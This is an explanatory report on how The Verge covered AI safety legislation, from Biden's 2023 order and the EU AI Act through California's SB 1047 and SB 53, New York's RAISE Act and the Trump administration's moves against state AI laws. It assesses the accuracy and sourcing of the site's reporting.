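# The Verge's coverage of AI safety legislation and policy fights

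## The Verge's policy reporters and the first AI rules they covered

The Verge is an American technology news site based in New York. The digital publisher Vox Media launched it in November 2011, and Nilay Patel has edited it since 2014. The site made its name with gadget news and reviews, but it also has a policy desk. Its reporters have covered the European Union's AI Act, President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, California's AI safety bills, and the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and set its own terms for AI models.

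Several of the early stories are short news reports, written around the day of an announcement. What readers learn from them depends a good deal on whose words they include. Direct comment is an answer to a reporter's questions or a statement sent to the newsroom. A public statement is a line the reporter takes from a press release, speech, letter, post or another outlet, without the chance to ask a follow-up question.

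### Owners and reporters

Four journalists stand out in the site's coverage of AI policy. The Verge's December 2025 masthead listed Adi Robertson as senior tech and policy editor, Lauren Feiner as senior policy reporter and Hayden Field as senior AI reporter, all under "Policy". It listed Tina Nguyen, who writes the subscriber newsletter Regulator, as a senior reporter under "Features". Emilia David, who wrote the site's report on Biden's order, was no longer listed. Feiner spent five years covering tech policy at CNBC, according to the biography published with Feiner's *Trump signs executive order to review AI models before they're released* (2026).

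The Verge changed owners in 2026, when Vox Media broke up. James Murdoch's investment company bought New York Magazine, Vox.com and the podcast network for more than $300 million, and Penske Media acquired the rest a month later, according to TheWrap's *Penske Acquires Remaining Vox Media Brands One Month After Murdoch*. Penske owns Variety, Rolling Stone and The Hollywood Reporter, and had been Vox Media's largest shareholder. Its June 2026 announcement placed The Verge in a new subsidiary, PMX, in which Vox Media's existing shareholders keep a minority stake.

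Both owners have had dealings with companies that The Verge's policy reporters write about. On May 29, 2024, Vox Media agreed to license its archives to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for training AI models. The agreement runs for several years, according to Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024). According to OpenAI's *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024), ChatGPT would credit Vox Media's brands and send readers to them in return, and Vox Media would use OpenAI's technology to build products for consumers and advertisers. The Verge's *Vox Media and The Atlantic sign content deals with OpenAI* identified Vox Media as the site's parent company, and its subheading described OpenAI as seeking to "lock down training data — and avoid lawsuits".

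Policy stories are a harder test, because OpenAI has a stake in nearly every AI law. The Verge's *Ethics Statement*, as of December 2025, forbids staff to invest in companies they cover or accept gifts from them. It also commits the site to reminding readers of its ties when it writes directly about a major investor's business. That commitment does not apply to OpenAI, which bought a licence rather than shares, and the statement does not name OpenAI. It is unclear whether policy stories routinely mentioned the agreement, or what happened to it after the sale. Penske's announcement covers the brands, an advertising marketplace and a data platform, but not the OpenAI contract.

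Penske had already sued Google, an AI developer, over AI Overviews, the machine-written answers at the top of search results, which it blamed for lost traffic and revenue. A US judge dismissed the case, according to *Penske AI Overviews lawsuit dismissed because 'no formal bargain' struck with Google* (Tobitt, 2026). All of this gives readers of a story about OpenAI or Google a reason to look for a disclosure, though it isn't evidence that an owner shaped a particular article.

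### What an executive order, a state law and an EU regulation can do

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, not a statute. It can direct how agencies use powers that Congress or the Constitution has already granted, but it cannot create a new crime or fine. A later president can easily revoke it, a weakness Gizmodo pointed out when Biden signed the AI order.

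A state law needs a vote of the legislature and, ordinarily, the governor's signature. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the state's 2024 AI safety bill. Once in force, a state law binds companies that do business in the state until the legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down or federal law displaces it. Displacement by federal law is called preemption. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state laws explicitly by passing a statute that bars states from legislating on a subject. Courts can also infer preemption, for example where a company could not obey both the federal and the state rule. An executive order with no statute behind it cannot preempt state law, which is the central legal difficulty in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws.

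An EU regulation is legislation. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of member states' governments, adopt it together, and it applies directly in all 27 countries without a vote in national parliaments. The AI Act also applies to providers outside Europe if they put an AI system on the EU market, and in some cases if people in the EU use only the system's output, according to Linklaters in *EU – The AI Act reaches the finish line*. In its coverage of Biden's order, Fortune (2023) observed that companies working across several regions tend to want a single set of rules and so follow the strictest, which in technology has meant the EU's.

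### Biden's order of October 30, 2023

The Verge reported on the expected order on October 27 in a link post, *President Joe Biden may issue a major executive order regarding artificial intelligence* (2023). The post previewed easier immigration for skilled workers, new government offices and more use of AI across federal programs, but did not mention safety testing.

It did three days later. David's report, The Verge's *Biden releases AI executive order directing agencies to develop safety guidelines* (2023), opened with the fact that the order followed a series of non-binding agreements with AI companies, and then set out eight goals:

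- new standards for AI safety and security
- protection of privacy
- equity and civil rights
- the interests of consumers, patients and students
- support for workers
- innovation and competition
- US leadership in AI
- responsible and effective use of AI by the government itself

The list is accurate and follows the headings of the fact sheet that the White House issued with the order. The order presents the same eight subjects as guiding principles, in a different sequence and with much more argument. On civil rights, for instance, the order commits the administration not to "tolerate the use of AI to disadvantage" people who already lack equal opportunity, and mentions hiring, housing and healthcare. The Week's *Biden signs executive order to regulate generative AI* reproduced the eight goals from David's article and credited The Verge.

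The best source for the rest of the article is an automated summary that cut its 555 words to 168. According to the summary, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for "red teaming" AI models before release, which means attacking them on purpose to find their weak points. The Departments of Energy and Homeland Security would address threats to infrastructure and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity risks. The summary misnames NIST as the "National Institute of Standards and Safety". It also mentions guidelines for landlords, federal benefits programs and contractors to keep AI from making discrimination worse.

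The Verge's article gives one sentence to the only hard duty that Biden's order put on private companies, saying that developers of large models "like OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama 2" must share safety test results. The sentence describes the duty correctly but is misleading about who owed it. The duty applied to a model only if its training had used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token of text. The largest Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the general threshold. The duty was for the next generation of models. A senior official told reporters that the threshold would "not catch any system currently on the market", according to CIO Dive.

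Besides test results, developers above the threshold had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and how they protected those weights from theft, according to Clifford Chance's *Biden Executive Order on AI* (2023). Cloud providers also had to report, according to Dougall and Ostrowski's (2024) summary for the legal site Lawfare.

Biden's lawyers based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defense. The order gave the government little other enforcement power, and White House officials conceded that broader enforcement was up to Congress, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2023). In the same story, Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, said that companies "can't grade their own homework". That somewhat overstated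 what the order did, since companies would still run their own tests, though to NIST's standards, and give the government the results.

The summary of David's article contains no quotations, so it is unclear whether David interviewed anyone for it. Officials were giving interviews, since Zients spoke to NPR and Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, spoke to CNBC.

The order lasted less than fifteen months, bearing out Gizmodo's warning. President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of the new term, according to an update to Werner (2024), *White House Touts Key AI Actions Following Executive Order*. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reporting quarterly but had not finalized it, so developers' duty to report ended with the order.

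### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into tiers by the harm they could do. It bans the uses in its top tier, such as "social scoring" of citizens and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The next tier, high-risk systems, includes software that ranks job applicants, decides on credit or helps the police, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Providers may sell these systems but must manage their risks, keep records, use suitable data and build in human oversight. A lighter tier covers chatbots and deepfakes, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act adds no new duties for spam filters and most other software.

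General-purpose models, which can do many tasks and power products like ChatGPT, did not fit this scheme, and lawmakers added separate rules for them late. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's figure.

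The Verge's reporting began with the European Commission's first proposal in April 2021, under the headline "EU outlines wide-ranging AI regulation but leaves the door open for police surveillance". The emphasis on police was sound. Facial recognition in public places was still dividing negotiators two and a half years later, and the final Act lets police use it live for a short list of purposes, such as finding a missing person. The Verge also warned that the proposal would go through many changes and take years to become law, which it did, taking more than three.

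The biggest of those changes appears in the report of December 8, 2023, the day Parliament and Council reached a provisional deal. ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, and The Verge's *EU reaches provisional agreement on AI Act, paving way for landmark law* (2023) covered general-purpose models first. It listed requirements for risk assessments, adversarial testing, incident reports, and "detailed summaries" of training content, and noted that companies like OpenAI had so far refused to give such summaries. It then covered the right to complain about AI systems, the fines and the bans. High-risk systems, the part of the Act with the most obligations, were mentioned only in half a sentence about the right to an explanation of their decisions.

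The article rests on a press release, and its list of bans closely tracks the European Parliament's wording. It makes an important error in limiting the ban on scraping facial images to CCTV footage. The Act bans untargeted scraping from CCTV footage or the internet, where the best-known face-search companies got their pictures. The lowest band of fines was 7.5 million euros or 1.5 percent of turnover in the deal, but the final law lowered the percentage to 1. The article forecast that the law would not come into force before 2025. The law entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its first bans applied only from February 2, 2025. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), a separate press release on the same deal, also presented the Act as a way to stimulate investment and innovation, an aim The Verge left out.

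The December 8 report quotes no named person, either from an interview or from a public statement. That is fairly common in a story written on a Friday night about a deal that had just closed, but it means the report has no comment from the Parliament's negotiators, digital rights groups, or the governments of France, Germany and Italy, whose late push for self-regulation the article mentions. It also includes no reply from OpenAI to the remark about its training data.

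Six days later the site published a longer analysis, *The EU AI Act passed* (2023), this time with direct comment. Navrina Singh, founder of the AI governance company Credo AI and a member of the US national AI advisory committee, sent a statement urging regulators to help organizations of all sizes build AI that is "both transparent and accountable". She also pointed to a lack of standards and benchmarks. Credo AI sells software for complying with such rules, so Singh had a commercial interest as well as an expert's. NYU Stern's Center for Business and Human Rights lists the article among the press appearances of Paul M. Barrett, one of its researchers. Singh and Barrett both worked in the United States, which fits the article's main subject, what American lawmakers might learn from the EU. The article cautiously suggested that they might borrow the rules on data transparency, or go easier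 on general-purpose models, without copying the EU's risk tiers.

The analysis explained those tiers and reported some member states' worry that strict rules would drive away investment. Its headline wrongly announced that the Act had passed, though the text acknowledged that it was not final. The article also said the Act would not apply retroactively to existing models. Under the final text, however, providers of general-purpose models already on the market before August 2, 2025 must comply, but they get two more years to do so, until August 2, 2027.

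Parliament approved the Act on March 13, 2024, by 523 votes to 46, according to Meyer's (2024) *Here's what's in the EU AI Act, which just got approved*. The Council gave final approval on May 21, as Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act to become law this summer* reported. In July, when the EU published the full text, The Verge's *The compliance countdown has started for AI companies operating in the EU* explained the deadlines. Its account of the history is imprecise. It describes the law as officially passing in March after two years of back and forth, but the proposal was nearly three years old by then, and the article omits the Council's vote in May. Its short description of the Act covers bans on certain uses and transparency requirements for developers but again omits the high-risk tier.

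Lawmakers later loosened the rules for the high-risk tier. In March 2024, SecurityWeek reported that all the rules, including those for high-risk systems, would be in force by mid-2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission confirmed the start of that ban in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026).

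| Part of the AI Act | Start date in the 2024 text | Start date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Not in the Act | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in listed fields, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
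| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

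## California's vetoed AI safety bill and the state laws that followed

In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on developers of very costly AI models. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, and the legislature did not override the veto. Wiener later introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025.

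### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure as in Biden's order, and that computing power cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model, or adapted it with further training, would have taken on a developer's duties only after spending more than $10 million on it. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation.

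Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harm" and when it would shut the model down. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model committing what would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

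The shutdown requirement applied only to training and to copies the developer controlled, so a company that had published its model for anyone to download did not need a way to shut down other people's copies. News stories called the requirement a "kill switch", which made it sound broader than it was.

Developers could not punish employees or contractors for taking concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. The protection applied even if the company had broken no law, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could sue developers for damages, court orders, and penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computation used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, those maximum penalties were about $10 million and $30 million.

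Wiener made the bill less strict in August 2024. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists the changes. Wiener removed a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and moved its main tasks to an existing agency under an enlarged Board of Frontier Models. Company officers would no longer have to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Developers had to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, instead of providing "reasonable assurance". Penalties applied only to violations that caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

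Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* described that last change as the most important. It said the change, which the AI company Anthropic had requested, "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill. Calvin, whose group wanted the bill to pass, presented it as a clarification. Other amendments tightened the bill by requiring developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, and requiring auditors to follow binding rules.

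### The Verge's report on the veto

The Verge's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill* came out on the day of the veto, a Sunday. It gives both dollar thresholds and describes the main duties correctly, but its sentence on the amendments is ambiguous. It describes them as "removing proposals for a new regulatory agency and giving the state attorney general" the right to sue before an incident happens. A reader could easily conclude that the amendments granted that power, when they mostly took it away.

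The Verge gave Newsom the most space, quoting several passages of his veto message and then reproducing it in full. It next cited Wiener's post on X, in which he called the veto a "setback" and warned that AI companies now faced no binding restrictions from US policymakers. The Verge took the views of two AI companies from letters they had sent in August. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told Wiener that the bill would slow progress and that regulation should be left to the federal government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs".

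Only Google and Meta commented directly to The Verge, both by email, and both welcomed the veto. Google thanked Newsom for helping California lead in "responsible AI tools", and Meta argued that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". The article does not mention Vox Media's licensing agreement with OpenAI, which was four months old at the time.

The Verge listed Elon Musk, several Hollywood figures and two unions as supporters, but it did not name any of the three sponsoring groups or quote an independent safety researcher. It also did not mention that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, backed the bill. Supporters' views were easy to find. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, included statements from all three sponsors and a quotation from Hinton, who wanted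 "legislation with real teeth". In the same release, Calvin called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

Two reports from August quote neither a sponsor nor an independent researcher. The Verge's *OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress* printed Kwon's letter in full, along with Wiener's reply. Wiener pointed out that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so moving headquarters would not help, and that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision. A week later, The Verge's *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill* quoted Wiener again, while OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment and pointed to their letters. The article still names Anthropic as a critic of the bill, although an update the next day added Amodei's more favorable assessment.

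The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* doesn't quote supporters either, but it names the Center for AI Safety and "prominent AI researchers" among them and discloses that the paper's own editorial board also supported the bill. In an interview earlier that month, Newsom told the newspaper that with a bill like this, the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was". The Los Angeles Times also reported that Newsom had enlisted experts to help design new safeguards. The Verge left this out, so its coverage doesn't explain Google's reference to the governor's "responsible AI initiative".

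### Model size or risky use

Newsom argued mainly that SB 1047 should have regulated AI models by how people use them rather than by their size. He wrote in his veto message that the bill "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performs them, whether or not the system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. A smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous and escape the rules, he argued, leaving the public with a "false sense of security". In a passage quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, he nonetheless agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

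A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, drawing on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, gave a blunt reply. Opponents had feared that the bill would burden small developers and had demanded guarantees that it would apply only to big companies. Supporters gave those guarantees, and then the governor faulted the bill for leaving out small models. The post also argued that regulating how AI is used would not prevent the harms the bill targeted. If terrorists fine-tune a company's model to help with an attack, a rule against that use is worthless because they will not obey it.

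Supporters of SB 1047 have the better argument about use. A firm that used a covered model to summarize its email would have had no duties under the bill, which applied to developers and operators of large computing clusters. The harms in the bill depend on what a model can do, whoever uses it, and the developer is well placed to test for that before release. Newsom's point about size is stronger. A model that cost $50 million to train would have been exempt, however dangerous it turned out to be, and a California State Assembly committee noted that only new legislation could change the $100 million training-cost threshold.

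### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers for an alternative. One was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, who had publicly opposed SB 1047 and whose AI startup had raised $230 million (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener changed SB 53 to follow its recommendations more closely.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is mostly about disclosure. It covers frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, which the law identifies by the computing power used to train them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and respond to serious incidents. They must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and send summaries of their risk assessments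 to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to Lima-Strong's *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (2025). The office takes incident reports from companies and the public. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

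Hayden Field covered the signing in The Verge's *SB 53, the landmark AI transparency bill, is now law in California*. Field took most of the description from the governor's press release, but added the useful warning that companies that lobby against regulation often offer voluntary frameworks in its place, and that a law that lets each company write its own framework may require little of it. Still, SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks, which is more than a voluntary promise.

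Field noted that the later bill left out third-party evaluations. It also left out the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Lawmakers narrowed incident reporting in the weeks before they passed the bill. San Francisco Public Press reported that this change made reporting depend on whether an incident later leads to deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses, and so turned an early warning system into "an exercise in post-disaster documentation". Illinois lawmakers have since passed a bill that would have an independent auditor check whether developers follow their own policies. It was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

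Most AI companies at first opposed SB 53, publicly or privately. Field reported that Anthropic endorsed it after weeks of negotiation over the wording, while Meta launched a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums, to influence AI legislation in California. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat companies as complying with its rules if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. After the bill became law, Lima-Strong reported that Meta called it "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was "pleased", although trade groups whose members include some of these companies had urged a veto.

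It also contains a clear error. Field wrote that SB 1047 "would have required all AI developers, especially makers of models" costing $100 million or more, to test for specific risks, but the bill did not require testing by developers whose models fell below its thresholds. The Verge had correctly reported a year earlier, in its story on the veto, that the bill covered only companies with a model that cost over $100 million to train or $10 million to fine-tune. Opponents had often argued that SB 1047 would hurt small developers, and Field's error makes that argument sound more plausible than it was.

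### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally much closer to SB 1047. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote it, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then struck out the text and replaced it with language nearly identical to SB 53, according to people who had seen the draft and spoke to Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025).

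Field (2025) reported in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* that the original bill barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. The rewrite removed that clause, lowered the fines and gave companies longer to report incidents. Hochul signed the original act in December 2025, on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Field mistakenly wrote that the version signed in December already lacked the clause.

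Field's main discovery was an advertising campaign by the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and a number of universities. The ads claimed that the RAISE Act would "stifle job growth". Field estimated from Meta's public ad library that the campaign cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. The Verge asked the universities whether they knew about the campaign. Only Northeastern replied, and it offered no comment before publication. The article shows that the universities belonged to the group, but not that any of them approved or paid for the ads, so the headline's claim that they "were part of the push" is somewhat overstated.

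Far more money went into the campaign against Bores's run for Congress in Manhattan. Field named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the backers of the super PAC Leading the Future. Its first ads attacked the RAISE Act. City & State (2026) reported that a later ad, from an affiliate, accused Bores of profiting from technology for immigration enforcement while he worked at the data company Palantir. Bores's campaign called the ad's statements false and defamatory.

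Leading the Future spent over $7 million against Bores, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, while Public First Action, which Anthropic helps to fund, spent $10 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so his win is hard to call a victory for Leading the Future's cause. Bores had also been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

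New York's final RAISE Act uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the old and new penalties.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 text | RAISE Act, final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of training computation cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
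| Maximum penalty, later violations | 30% of training computation cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since January 1, 2026 | Superseded | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

New York has been preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. A new office in the Department of Financial Services has opened registration for large developers, and Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Hochul has also raised the possibility of requiring a kill switch. *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) described the idea as following California's lead.

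### Colorado's AI law

Colorado regulated uses of AI, as Newsom's veto message had recommended, but its law also ran into trouble. The 2024 Colorado AI Act covered "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence important decisions about people's access to jobs, health care, education or housing. It required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, in which automated decisions treat or affect protected groups unequally, and called for risk-management programs and impact assessments. A company that screened job applicants with AI, for example, would have had to assess whether the software disadvantaged some groups.

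Governor Jared Polis signed the act despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and it never took effect. Elon Musk's xAI challenged it in court with the US Justice Department's support, and on April 27, 2026, a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing it, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*.

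On May 14 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* shows that it also drops the impact assessments. The remaining rules cover transparency, documentation and consumer rights when an automated tool materially influences an important decision. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

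## The Trump administration's attempt to override state AI laws

In 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws like California's and Colorado's. They first sought a moratorium, an act of Congress that would bar states from passing or enforcing their own AI laws for a set time. Congress rejected it twice. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order that relied instead on lawsuits and threats to withhold federal grants.

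### Two defeats in Congress

The first moratorium was part of Trump's tax and spending package, the "Big Beautiful Bill". The moratorium the House passed would have lasted ten years. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, a margin cited in Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*.

Republican leaders tried again in November, this time through the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Trump supported them, posting on November 18 that "overregulation by the States" was threatening economic growth (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*). But two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, openly opposed a moratorium, and Congress left it out of the defense bill too.

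### The leaked draft

On November 19, while the defense bill was still under negotiation, the White House circulated a six-page draft order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". The Verge obtained a copy, which Nguyen described in detail in *Here's the Trump executive order that would ban state AI laws*. The Information, Reuters and Semafor also reported on the draft, and Transformer, an AI news site, later published the full text. *Trump administration eyes sweeping federal power over AI, draft order shows* (Macias, 2025) reports that Fox News had a copy marked "Deliberative / Predecisional / Draft". Because so many newsrooms had the same document, there was little doubt that it was real.

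Nguyen's report described the main parts of the plan correctly. A Justice Department task force would sue states, and the Commerce Department would identify offending laws and the states that might lose broadband money over them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would look for ways to override state rules. Nguyen also cited a Punchbowl News report that the order was a backup in case Congress left the moratorium out of the defense bill, which is what happened.

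The headline and opening sentence overstate the draft order's legal force. The order could not have banned state laws or given the federal government "unilateral power over regulating artificial intelligence", because no statute authorized it. Much later in the article, Nguyen acknowledged that parts of the order "could easily be challenged in court".

The only direct comment came from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Nguyen wrote that Thierer had originated the moratorium idea. Thierer questioned whether the threat to broadband grants was big enough and said it "might take multiple budget revocations or limitations" to move a state the size of California. His doubts are valuable because he supports the policy, but the article has no comment from anyone who supported the state laws.

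It also quotes Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, who suggested at a Politico event in September that California's disclosure bill might lead to "woke AI" but admitted he did not know its details. Nguyen included the admission but did not explain that the bill, SB 53, concerned catastrophic risks and had nothing to do with a model's politics.

### The column on David Sacks

Nguyen's next article, a column titled *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws* and last updated on November 25, argued that the draft order would have made Sacks "the US's AI policy gatekeeper". Sacks, a venture capitalist, was then Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, and has since left the post. The agencies carrying out the order would have had to consult him, while the draft did not mention several bodies with technical expertise.

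Much of the inside account comes from an unnamed "tech policy adviser close to the White House", who described Sacks's motives and an informal alliance of officials against him. The adviser said power grab was "too strong of a term" for the draft and preferred "consolidation", but the column's subheading called it a "power play". Two weeks later, The Verge's report on the signing opened with an order "aiming to grab unilateral power", referring to power for the federal government rather than for Sacks.

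Three people spoke on the record. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, expected the order to work mainly through "a chilling effect on state legislation". The other two, Riki Parikh and Brendan Steinhauser, both work for the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group. The White House press office refused to comment on the record and asked for the names of Nguyen's sources. The closest thing to a defense of Sacks is the unnamed adviser's remark that Sacks wanted to preserve "America's competitive edge".

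The draft's wording supports only part of Nguyen's argument. The best available text is *Rumored Trump EO*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its writer transcribed Transformer's copy with ChatGPT and checked it quickly. Sacks is the only adviser the FTC and FCC must consult. For the Commerce Department's list and the task force, he is one of four White House advisers to be consulted, and the task force need only consult them "from time to time". The section on grants does not mention him. Having to consult Sacks also doesn't mean needing his approval, so "gatekeeper" is a prediction about his influence, not a description of a formal power.

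The column also overstated the exclusions. It listed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy among the missing bodies, but the office's director, Michael Kratsios, was one of the four advisers under another title. The column also said the government could pull "any federal funding", including highway money, but the draft told agencies to look at discretionary grants, which they have some freedom to award or refuse. Most federal highway money reaches states through formulas set by Congress.

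The Verge wrote in its headline that Sacks's effort "blew up in his face", which was premature. Trump did not sign the draft on the rumored date of November 21, but he signed a revised version less than three weeks later with Sacks looking on. In the article itself, The Verge wrote more cautiously that the backlash had made the White House back off "temporarily".

### How the signed order works

The order's official text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department could already sue states, so the order created a dedicated team but no new legal power. Its suggested arguments include that state laws conflict with existing federal regulations and that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.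 Courts have long held that the Constitution stops states from placing excessive burdens on trade across their borders, even where Congress has passed no law. Transformer noticed that the commerce argument closely resembled an idea published in September by Andreessen Horowitz, one of Leading the Future's backers.

The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A state with a law on the list would lose "non-deployment funds" from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for rural internet connections. These funds are savings left for purposes other than building networks. Neither of The Verge's reports on the order mentions that only these funds were at risk,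 so readers could easily think that rural households would lose their new connections.

Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state without a conflicting AI law might have to refrain from passing one to get a grant. A state that already had such a law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

The FTC's part relies on an unusual legal theory. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. Under the theory, a state law that makes a company change a model's truthful answers forces it to deceive its customers, so the federal ban overrides the state law. The order told the FTC to explain this in a policy statement, which does not bind courts. The theory fits Colorado's law poorly because software that ranks job applicants produces scores and predictions, and a company can often make these fairer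 without stating anything false.

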